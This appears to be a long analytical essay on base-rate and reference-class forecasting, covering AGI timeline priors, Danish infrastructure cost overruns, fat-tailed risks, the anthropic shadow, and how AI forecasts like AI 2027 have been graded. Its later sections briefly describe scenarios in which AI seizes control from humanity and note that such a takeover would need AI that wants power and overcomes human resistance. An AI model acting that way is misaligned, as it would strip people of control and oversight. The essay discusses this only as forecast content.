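Davidson did not test his method on older technologies, but he suggested listing what people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking whether the method would have given sensible probabilities. He also proposed collecting predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed wildly ambitious at the time and counting how many came true. Those predictions are close to the class Hanson proposed to the Extropians in 2005, events that the predictor said were unlike anything before. Nobody seems to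 have compiled exactly that class, but several researchers have scored related predictions.

In 1967 the scenario writer Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had the list judged for his 2002 paper *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications had come true, which is a good result for predictions called very likely, but fewer than half had in other fields, which is a poor one. Albright thought the successful forecasts had benefited from long, steady trends in the underlying technology, such as the falling cost of computing.

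In 2022, the forecasting consultancy Arb Research scored predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made about the real future, excluding the plots of their novels. Among the predictions that had clearly succeeded or failed, Asimov and Clarke were right a little less than half the time, and Heinlein about a quarter. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how surprising each prediction was. Someone who predicts faster aircraft every year can easily have a higher share of correct predictions than someone who foresees communications satellites but gets three other bold predictions wrong.

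Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined 95 predictions of human-level AI that had a usable date. More than a third predicted that it would arrive about 15 to 25 years later. The paper also reported that experts' dates were much like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

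The failed predictions of human-level AI all concern the same event, so they cannot be treated as independent trials or counted as dozens of separate pieces of evidence against current predictions. Until human-level AI arrives, every date that passes is a failure, however many people chose it. The failures are better evidence that people like to choose dates about two decades away, which is a reason to distrust a date that has no other support. Karnofsky cites a study that found early hype about AI was real but that people commonly exaggerate it.

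None of these collections settles the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Most items on Kahn and Wiener's list were ordinary improvements, the novelists made predictions of every kind, and Armstrong and Sotala's predictions count as only one case. To build Hanson's reference class without the selective recall that Yudkowsky feared, researchers would need to search old books and newspapers using a rule they fixed in advance.

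Laplace's rule would be more useful for such a collection than for AGI, because the predictions would concern many separate events. If the researchers found 30 predictions and two had come true by their dates, the rule would give the next one a probability of 3/32, or about 9 percent. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a prediction could reasonably start there, although most people who ask about AI or fusion know much more.

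### Do these priors only return their assumptions?

In a LessWrong comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 visual guide to the framework, one reader rejected the idea of a first-trial chance, arguing that research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. The reader called the resulting prior "useless" rather than semi-informative.

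This objection has some force. A first-trial chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a calendar-year estimate of 1.5 percent for 2036, and a chance of 1 in 3,000 gives 0.5 percent. For small values, the estimate is almost proportional to the first-trial chance the forecaster chose. Davidson also says he sometimes adjusted the inputs after considering whether the resulting date for AGI seemed reasonable. This may make his beliefs more consistent, but it means the output is not an independent check on them.

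The calculation still shows which beliefs are consistent with each other. It shows that decades of failure alone do not make it very unlikely that AGI will arrive soon, and that a growing field needs a different forecast from a stagnant one. Two people who disagree can use it to find out whether they differ over how hard the task looked in 1956, how quickly research is growing, or something the model leaves out.

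The prior can also show how strong the evidence about AI itself needs to be. Karnofsky uses it in roughly this way, listing it among the arguments about the burden of proof and basing his own forecast on other methods as well. To make the comparison exact, convert each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Then

odds after the evidence = prior odds × strength of the evidence

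The prior for AGI by 2060 is 13 percent, or odds of 0.15. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at about 50 percent, or odds of 1. Moving from the prior to his forecast requires evidence about seven times as likely if the technology arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. For 2036, the prior is 8 percent, and Karnofsky said only that the chance was more than 10 percent. A forecast of exactly 10 percent would need little extra evidence, but a higher one would need more. These comparisons are rough because the prior and Karnofsky's forecasts define the technology slightly differently.

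How much evidence a forecast needs depends on the forecaster's prior. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance by 2100. To reach that figure from the central prior of 20 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 8. The multiplier is about 4 from the aggressive prior of 35 percent and 38 from the cautious prior of 5 percent. An expert survey or a trend in computing power might be enough for a forecaster who starts at 20 percent but far from enough for one who starts at 5 percent.

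## When do base rates mislead even if the class is well chosen?

A forecaster can choose her reference class before seeing the results, fill it with similar cases, and still get a badly wrong answer, sometimes because the world has changed since those cases happened.

### When the rate has jumped

Suppose some kind of event happened in about 2 percent of years for a century and then began to happen in 10 percent of them. A forecaster who averages over the whole record will catch up very slowly. After ten years at the new rate, she has seen about three events in 110 years, so she estimates 2.7 percent. After 50 years, she is at 4.7 percent. She needs a hundred years to get halfway to the new rate, because only then does her record contain as many new years as old ones, and 700 years to reach 9 percent. If the old record covers n years, then t years after the change her estimate has moved this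 fraction of the way:

t / (n + t)

A longer record is usually an advantage, but here it makes the delay worse.

She could use only the last 20 years. The old years would then drop out fairly soon, but 20 years is a small sample. Even at the new rate, a 20-year period has a 12 percent chance of containing no events. It may be better to keep the long record and check whether recent years fit it. At 2 percent a year, the chance of three or more events in a decade is less than one in a thousand, so a forecaster who sees three should suspect a new rate at once. The cluster is weaker evidence if she was watching a thousand such rates, since at least one of them would probably show a cluster like this by luck.

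Neither check works until the extra events have begun, so she has to follow the causes to notice sooner. Slow updating from old rates may be one reason superforecasters have underestimated recent progress in AI.

An outdated rate can also make a forecast too pessimistic. In 2006 Denmark's transport ministry introduced a budgeting model because several government construction projects had gone far over budget. According to Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, the model required an outside review of each budget and added a 30 percent reserve to the base estimate. Rigsrevisionen's *Report about the Danish Ministry of Transport and Housing's budgeting* (2019) found that the ministry had overestimated the final cost of 25 of the 32 road projects completed under the model, by DKK 3.9 billion in total. The 32 projects also left about DKK 7.7 billion of their reserves unspent. Together, the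 two sums are about a third of the money parliament had granted. World Highways (2019), a trade magazine, gives the same proportion and reports that the head of the Road Directorate rejected the auditors' criticism.

The old overruns came from estimates engineers had made under the old rules. If the reviews made estimates more realistic, or engineers became more cautious, a reserve designed for the old errors would be too large. A fall in construction prices could have had the same effect, so the figures don't prove the reform was responsible. Denmark has since given roads a smaller reserve. A comparison of Norwegian and Danish budgeting by Svejvig (2025) lists 15 percent for roads at the second review and 30 percent for other projects.

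### When the average never settles

The formula for correcting an intuitive estimate moves it toward the class mean, which assumes that the class has a mean and that the average of past cases approaches it as cases accumulate. Flyvbjerg (2020), in *The law of regression to the tail*, argues that this assumption is false for pandemics, earthquakes, wars and many other disasters, because extreme cases are so frequent and so large that the average keeps rising as more of them occur. He calls this regression to the tail, in contrast to regression to the mean, in which an unusual measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

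A simple model of such outcomes is a power law. The chance that an outcome is larger than x is

(m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible outcome, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large outcomes become rare. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less. When α is exactly 1, outcomes ten times as large are ten times as rare, so every tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the mean, which is infinite because there are infinitely many such ranges.

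Suppose every project of some type overruns by at least 10 percent and α is 1.5, so the mean is finite but the variance is not. Half of the projects overrun by less than 16 percent, and four-fifths by less than 29 percent. Yet the average overrun is 30 percent, because the remaining fifth overrun by an average of 88 percent.

This undermines the advice that a government paying for many projects can accept an even chance of an overrun on each. If it adds 16 percent to every budget, it will be short by an average of 14 percent of the base cost, because the savings on ordinary projects are too small to cover the few very large overruns. The 50 and 80 percent levels are still meaningful, even when α is so low that no average exists. But a budget set at the 80 percent level doesn't show how much the remaining fifth of projects will cost.

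A small class will usually hide the problem. In this example, the worst 1 percent of projects account for more than a fifth of the average. A class of 20 projects has an 82 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case its average will tend to be around 24 percent instead of 30. Cantarelli and colleagues quote average cost overruns of 157 percent for the Olympic Games and 73 percent for IT projects. Flyvbjerg considers both types fat-tailed, meaning they have this excess of extreme outcomes, so even those averages may be too low.

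The risk analyst Taleb (2020) goes further and calls variables with an exponent of 1 or less "simply, not forecastable", although he adds that we can still understand their properties. He writes that a million observations of some fat-tailed variables can mislead as much as one. A pandemic's average death toll must be finite because a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, but that limit is so far above any past death toll that it does little to make the past average useful.

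Flyvbjerg also warns that the current record will eventually be broken. This is true of any quantity without an upper limit, including many with thin tails, but fat-tailed quantities tend to break the record by much more. With an α of 1.5, the next record will on average be three times as large as the old one.

He mainly advises reducing the risk rather than forecasting it better. He says governments should "cut the tail" by acting early, for example by breaking the chain of infection before a pandemic grows, and should avoid fat-tailed risks where they can. For electricity, he recommends wind farms over nuclear power plants because builders can assemble them quickly from many similar parts, and they rarely go far over budget. A forecaster who must still give a number can give percentiles and say how much the average depends on the largest cases.

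### When cases are missing

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The ten people could be the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence depends on how he selected them.

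Project records often include only the projects that were finished. Seymour Fox's estimate that a curriculum takes seven to ten years left out the 40 percent of teams that gave up. Suppose 50 companies set out to build a new kind of reactor. After 20 years, 10 have built one, in an average of 12 years, while 25 have closed and 15 are still trying. A forecaster who learns only of the successes will expect the next company to take about 12 years, although only one company in five had a reactor after 20 years.

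Forecasters can correct this by making the list from records of starts, such as company registrations or permit applications, rather than from finished projects. They then count the 25 closures as failures and the 15 unfinished projects as taking more than 20 years.

### The anthropic shadow

Some disasters would have killed everyone who could have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record understate the risk. In their main example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among 100 planets like ours, about 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have one that people survive, and 45 would have one that kills everyone. Of the 55 planets still inhabited, 5, or about 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past, so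 a base rate drawn from their combined records would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster behind them is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, this share also approaches zero, no matter how dangerous the planets are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply the argument to estimates, based on traces on Earth, of the risks from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very large solar flares.

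Their remedy is to study the causes. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's path now, rather than the craters that past ones left. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the ages of planets instead. If events that destroy whole planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

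Thomas rejects the shadow argument. He agrees that survivors will tend to have seen fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but argues that survival is also evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel out. For example, suppose a record shows one eruption in 11 periods of a million years, and the true risk per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among planets that survived, this record is about four times as likely at the higher risk. But a planet has only about a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all 11 periods at the higher risk, compared with 39 percent at the lower risk, so survival favors the lower risk by about 280 to 1. Together, the record and survival favor the lower risk by about 72 to 1, which is the same answer as counting eruptions without considering extinction.

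*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that our own survival can count as evidence. A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that it never does, because we could not have observed anything else. The post gives the example of a Russian roulette player who picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger and lives. If she has to play again, she should keep the same gun because it is probably the safer one, even though she could not have observed her own death. A commenter objected that survivors should consider only worlds with survivors in them, but later withdrew the objection.

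Thomas finds one version of the argument that works, but it requires many inhabited planets and requires us to regard ourselves as a random sample of the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. Other choices of observers give different results, and nobody has a good way to decide what "the same point" means for aliens. This is the reference class problem again, applied to observers instead of projects. Thomas also expects disagreement about how to reason when an event determines how many people will exist.

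The critics seem to be right about the volcano. A long record without a fatal disaster is evidence that natural disasters of that kind are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers that people have only recently created, because the process that produces the danger has changed.

### When the case itself tells more

The railway from Copenhagen to Ringsted was Denmark's first new line in several decades, so the state rail agency, Banedanmark, had no comparable Danish projects to learn from and looked at foreign ones instead. In 2010 parliament approved DKK 11.5 billion, including DKK 2.6 billion for contingencies. Rigsrevisionen's *Report on the new capital budgeting model* (2015) records that halfway through the work, Banedanmark expected to spend only DKK 8.2 billion and none of the contingency money, although it had not yet signed some important contracts.

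With so few similar cases, a forecaster should give a wide range and rely more on broader classes. She should also pay more attention to evidence about the case. Multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, as in the comparison with Karnofsky's AGI forecasts, is known as Bayes' rule, and it shows how strong the evidence has to be. If the base rate is p, the event becomes more likely than not when the strength is greater than

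(1 − p) / p

Moving a forecast from a base rate of 3 percent to a probability of 50 percent takes evidence that is about 32 times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. The ratio rises to 99 for a base rate of 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent.

Three twentieth-century pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, each killed roughly a million people or more, so in January 2020 a forecaster could have started with a 3 percent chance of another within a year. Flyvbjerg describes how 10,000 Covid infections become 80,000 in nine days and 640,000 nine days later. Suppose that growth this fast, in several countries at once, is 200 times as likely if such a pandemic has begun than if one has not. The odds of a pandemic then rise from 3:97 to about 6:1, a probability of 86 percent. A forecaster who stayed at 3 percent because pandemics are rare would have ignored the evidence from this growth.

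The figure of 200 is invented. A real forecaster would have to estimate it, often best from another base rate, such as how many earlier outbreaks grew that fast and then died out. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Ten newspaper reports that all rely on one laboratory are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Thomas gives the example of Jones, a patient who tests negative for a disease that the test very rarely misses. Suppose a negative result is 100 times as likely if Jones is healthy as if he is ill, but his doctor was 99.9 percent sure before the test that he was ill. She should still think there is a 91 percent chance that he has the disease.

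### When people adapt to the forecast

A base rate for cost overruns can mislead when promoters lower their estimates to offset the correction. Suppose a tram will really cost 140 million, the honest estimate is 100 million, and the funder adds 40 percent to every estimate to allow for past overruns. A promoter who fears that 140 million will look too expensive can submit 71 million, which the funder will correct to about 100 million. The tram then overruns the submitted estimate by 97 percent. If enough promoters do this, the next reference class will show larger overruns, the funder will add a larger percentage, and promoters will have a reason to submit even lower estimates.

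The reserve can also increase spending. If contractors and managers know that another 40 million is available, they have less reason to resist extra costs, and the project may use all of it. If the project is then included in a reference class, its overrun will look like proof that such projects need 40 percent more than their estimates.

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, by Tim Neerup Themsen, describes a Danish rail project that ran into serious trouble even though the rail agency had prepared its budget by reference-class forecasting. In January 2009 parliament granted DKK 23.6 billion to replace every railway signaling system in the country. An audit by Rigsrevisionen (2017) found that the contingency money was gone, and put the delay at up to three years and the extra cost at about DKK 4.4 billion. Themsen reports that the agency's new management expected to use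 the whole reserve of DKK 4.3 billion, finish at least nine years late and reduce the project's ambitions.

Themsen concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate and cannot remove bias. He argues that people, documents and calculations all shape an estimate, so none of them provides an unbiased position from which to correct the others. Someone does always have to choose the cases and the size of the uplift, but that doesn't make all estimates equally biased, and Themsen studied only one project. In Park's comparison, the average overrun on British projects fell to 5 percent after planners there adopted the method.

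The extra cost in 2017 was also close to the size of the reserve, so the cost forecast was not far off at that stage. The schedule was much worse. The agency later cut back the project, so we can't tell from its final cost what the original plan would have cost. The auditors mostly blamed management, which no reserve could have fixed. The agency and its suppliers had disagreed about the schedule since 2014, and its managers had relied on incorrect and misleading information about progress.

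None of this proves that officials spent the money because it was available, and they left most of a similar reserve for Danish roads unspent. But Rigsrevisionen noted in its report on the Ringsted line that the budgeting model had no rule for what should happen to savings or whether a project could use them for something else. It recommended that the ministry consider shrinking the reserve as a project's risks disappear, and warned that the model must not lead to systematic overestimates. Funders can also have someone outside the project control the reserve and release it only for costs that project managers can justify.

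### The argument over bias

The uplifts rest on Flyvbjerg's theory that projects overrun mainly because of optimism and because promoters deliberately understate costs. Peter Love and his co-authors put more weight on complexity and error. Their case, as Cantarelli and colleagues summarize it, is that many people work on the estimates for a large project, so one person's optimism may not carry through to the final figure. Jeffrey Pinto, who has written with Love, adds that adjusting estimates by past overruns treats the effect without addressing its causes.

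Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered with five rules and accused Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui of violating them. Under these rules, researchers should measure every overrun in the same way, include all valid data, recognize that overruns are fat-tailed, accept that the root cause is behavioral bias, and correct estimates with reference-class forecasting or a similar method. The rules about measurement and data are good practice whichever side is right. The last two are the conclusions in dispute, so it is hardly fair to treat rejecting them as bad practice.

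Some of the disagreement may come from where each side starts measuring. If a bridge has an early estimate of 100 million, a contract for 130 million and a final cost of 140 million, it overran the estimate by 40 percent and the contract by about 8 percent. A planner who applies the 40 percent uplift to the contract price will set aside far too much.

Projects can also tend to run over budget without any optimism or dishonesty. Suppose two bridges will each cost 100 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120 million. A government that builds whichever looks cheaper will pick an estimate of 80 million three times out of four. The estimates it picks will average 90 million, even though the engineers had no tendency to guess low.

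An uplift corrects the average error whatever its cause, but the cause matters when someone asks for an exception. A team with a record of accurate estimates has a good claim to a smaller uplift if the error comes from optimism, as does a simple project if it comes from complexity. Love, Pinto and Lavagnon Ika argued in 2022 that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone.

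### How to notice in advance

Before using a reference class, a forecaster can compare the base rate in the earlier half of its cases with the rate in the later half. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, she should trust the later one. If they agree, she still has to check whether the rules, prices or technology have changed since the last case finished.

A forecaster can often detect a heavy tail by removing the largest case and recalculating the average. If the average falls by a quarter, it depends too much on one event, and the next large event could change it just as much. A short record can pass this test because nothing extreme has happened yet, so she should also check whether similar classes have produced extreme cases.

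A forecaster can test for missing cases by checking whether the list includes a failure she already knows about. If nearly all the ambitious projects in a class succeeded, the class probably came from a list of successes.

A forecaster can guard against ignoring evidence by writing down, before she investigates the case, what findings would raise her forecast from 3 percent to above 50 percent. If she can't think of any, she is just repeating the base rate. If she thinks many findings would be enough, she is probably overestimating how strong they are as evidence.

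Estimators may know what uplift the funder will add. If their base estimates fall after the funder announces the uplift, while the projects stay much the same, they are probably lowering their estimates to offset it. If an unusual number of projects finish just under their full budgets, including reserves, managers may be spending up to the limit.

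## How have the two approaches done at forecasting AI?

AI has changed enough since 2021 for people to score some forecasts from both approaches. Forecasts about AI cover what systems will be able to do, how fast people and companies will adopt them, and whether they will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster can be right about capability but wrong about adoption, and nobody can score the forecasts of catastrophe yet.

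### A story from 2021

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described the next five years of AI one year at a time. He posted the story in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When a development seemed implausible but he couldn't think of a better one, he kept it and moved on. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and wrote that anyone who later held the divergence against him should first produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

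In Kokotajlo's version of 2023, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training large models and earn the money back within about a year. By 2024 the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over computer chips. In 2025 researchers stop trying to make models bigger and instead let them run for longer before answering, in organized groups that he called bureaucracies. AI assistants finally become useful in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, but the world economy grows no faster than before.

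In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) picked out 35 predictions from the first three years of the story and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

He judged 19 of the 35 claims right, though the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. The claims about technology were more accurate than those about society. He considered Kokotajlo's figure for the computation in the largest training run of 2024 among the most impressive. He also thought the story had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

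Spicer graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Some were vague, such as "The hype is building", and a different grader could easily have reached a different total. His tally shows that the story was fairly accurate, but he had no base-rate forecast of the same claims to show how much better it was than a simpler method.

Kokotajlo discussed his mistakes with Clara Collier in an interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Collier points out that he expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also predicted that AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate political territories, which he now thinks was probably wrong. In 2021 many technology companies were using their moderation rules to influence public debate, and he assumed they would continue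 and use AI to do it, but many pulled back. He had also expected developers to create AI assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The assistants arrived roughly on time, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

The story would have helped a reader prepare for chatbots, a chip dispute and assistants by 2026, though preparing for an internet divided by propaganda would have wasted some effort.

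The published story also stops just before its most dramatic part. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world that year. He wanted this on record because he suspected that many readers found the story plausible without noticing where it led. The same reasoning produced both the accurate early years and the takeover, so the accuracy of the early years is some evidence for the takeover. But the early years tested only whether AI would keep improving, and a takeover also requires that AI rapidly improves itself, wants power and can defeat human resistance.

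The story does not cleanly test scenarios against other methods either, because it relied on extrapolated trends. Kokotajlo took much of his forecast of falling computing costs from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and he told Collier that he got his figures for the size of models by extending the trends in her work. He then used the story to work out what companies would do with such models.

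### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others published a more ambitious scenario, AI 2027. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming early in 2027. Its AI systems then speed up AI research so much that they far surpass the best human experts by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which AI takes control from humanity and another in which the company slows down and people keep control.

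The method was much the same as in 2021, with more research behind it. The summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, calls the scenario a "best guess" based on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The chief earlier success was Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but he also listed several things Kokotajlo got wrong.

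AI 2027 predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, but its writers also compared the project to wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare although nobody expects a real war to follow the script. The date was less firm than the title suggests. Alexander's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* notes that Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved from 2027 to 2028.

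### The argument over the timeline model

The scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One version started from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR gives tasks to skilled people and to AI systems, and records how long the people take. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes a given share of the time, such as 80 percent. Time horizons had been doubling every few months, and the model extended this growth until they were long enough for a superhuman coder.

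A blogger and computational physicist writing as titotal examined the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to many parts of the model, above all to the assumption that growth might be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the model, each took 10 percent less. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

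d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If d is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The starting point also makes little difference to when systems reach more modest targets, and it matters less than the choice of curve. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1,000 hours. A system that starts at one hour gets there in about 29 months, and one that starts at one minute gets there in about 37. If every doubling took 4.5 months, they would need 45 and 71 months.

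The modelers had a reason to expect acceleration. An AI that could do anything a person can do, given enough time, would have no limit on its horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point before such a system exists. This doesn't show that growth is already speeding up, or that 10 percent is the right figure. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger who had experimented with the code reports setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

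Lifland released an improved model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. That December, the AI Futures Project's longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticisms but admitted "a few outright errors". With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The modelers argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone.

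That is a reasonable defense of building models, and the corrected model still gave a substantial chance of an earlier date. But the corrections moved the median by 27 months, so the original model gave little support for choosing 2027 over 2029. Readers had good reason to take the scenario's proposed mechanism more seriously than its dates.

Later data have not settled whether growth is superexponential. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time. Growth has clearly sped up since the early years, but either superexponential growth or a single change to a faster steady rate would explain this.

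### How AI 2027 graded itself

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so if a measure rose by five points in a period when the scenario had it rising by ten, progress was at half the predicted pace. Across all the measures, they put progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

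| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65 percent depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace, so they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions separately would have given 75 percent, and taking their median 84 percent. They had a sensible reason for their method, and it was the least flattering of the three, but they were still judging their own work.

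They also graded the descriptive predictions and considered most of them on pace. Some of these were easy, and they admit that one long passage, on how companies train their models to follow rules, was already true when they published it. A reader commented that the claims about whether AI systems share human aims are hard to grade because nobody can measure this well.

Some of the measures used to judge the forecasts were also faulty. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose by only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59 percent of these problems had flawed checks that reject correct answers, which may partly explain the slow rise. Progress on time horizons was 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the original model but only 66 percent of the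 pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grading to make a new forecast. At 65 percent of the original pace, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication would come after about 32 months. The advance from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes that the later, stranger part of the scenario will lag by the same proportion as the first nine months, which mostly continued existing trends.

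The AI 2027 team revised its estimate of the pace of AI progress upward in July 2026. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Valuations were behind the scenario, which had the leading company worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

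The forecast for time horizons may be impossible to check. In a run of the original model that matches the scenario's speed, the length of tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would know by the end of 2026, even with good measurements, whether the rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

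### The forecasters people remember

The 2021 story is famous partly because it turned out well. Suppose 20 people each write a detailed scenario, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing that well by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If readers forget the other 19, that success will look like skill. Kokotajlo wrote his story for a workshop on writing scenarios, so a fairer test would score everything the participants produced.

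AI 2027 is a better test of its lead writer's skill than the 2021 story, because readers were already paying attention to him before they knew how accurate its forecasts would be. Those forecasts have been less accurate than the 2021 story's reputation would suggest, but still useful. Both stories have the same lead writer and cover the same burst of progress, so together they are only a little more informative than one.

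Another much-read forecast has a similar record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AGI would arrive by 2027. In *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), a reader graded eight of his main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade in importance. Some of the four without a verdict mattered a great deal to his argument.

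In the interview, Collier quoted a remark that "crazy bullish futurists" have been right about AI more often than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo agreed and cited Shane Legg, who, before co-founding the AI company DeepMind, had predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo also conceded that others, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had been too optimistic. The moderates did badly in this period, but his list was drawn from memory, a kind of evidence Yudkowsky distrusted in 2005. The list also starts in a decade when AI did well. One that began in the 1960s would include many bold forecasts of human-level AI that failed.

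### The persuasion tournament

The main test of forecasters who rely on base rates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to make predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and paid them partly for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

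The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
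| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the four surprises count as little more than one mistake, even though they were in the same direction.

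The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If superforecasters generally expect less change, that would explain why they were closer on climate and further off on AI.

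Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The rules benefited from questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. These results cover all the subjects together, but a rule that predicted no change would have failed badly on the AI tests.

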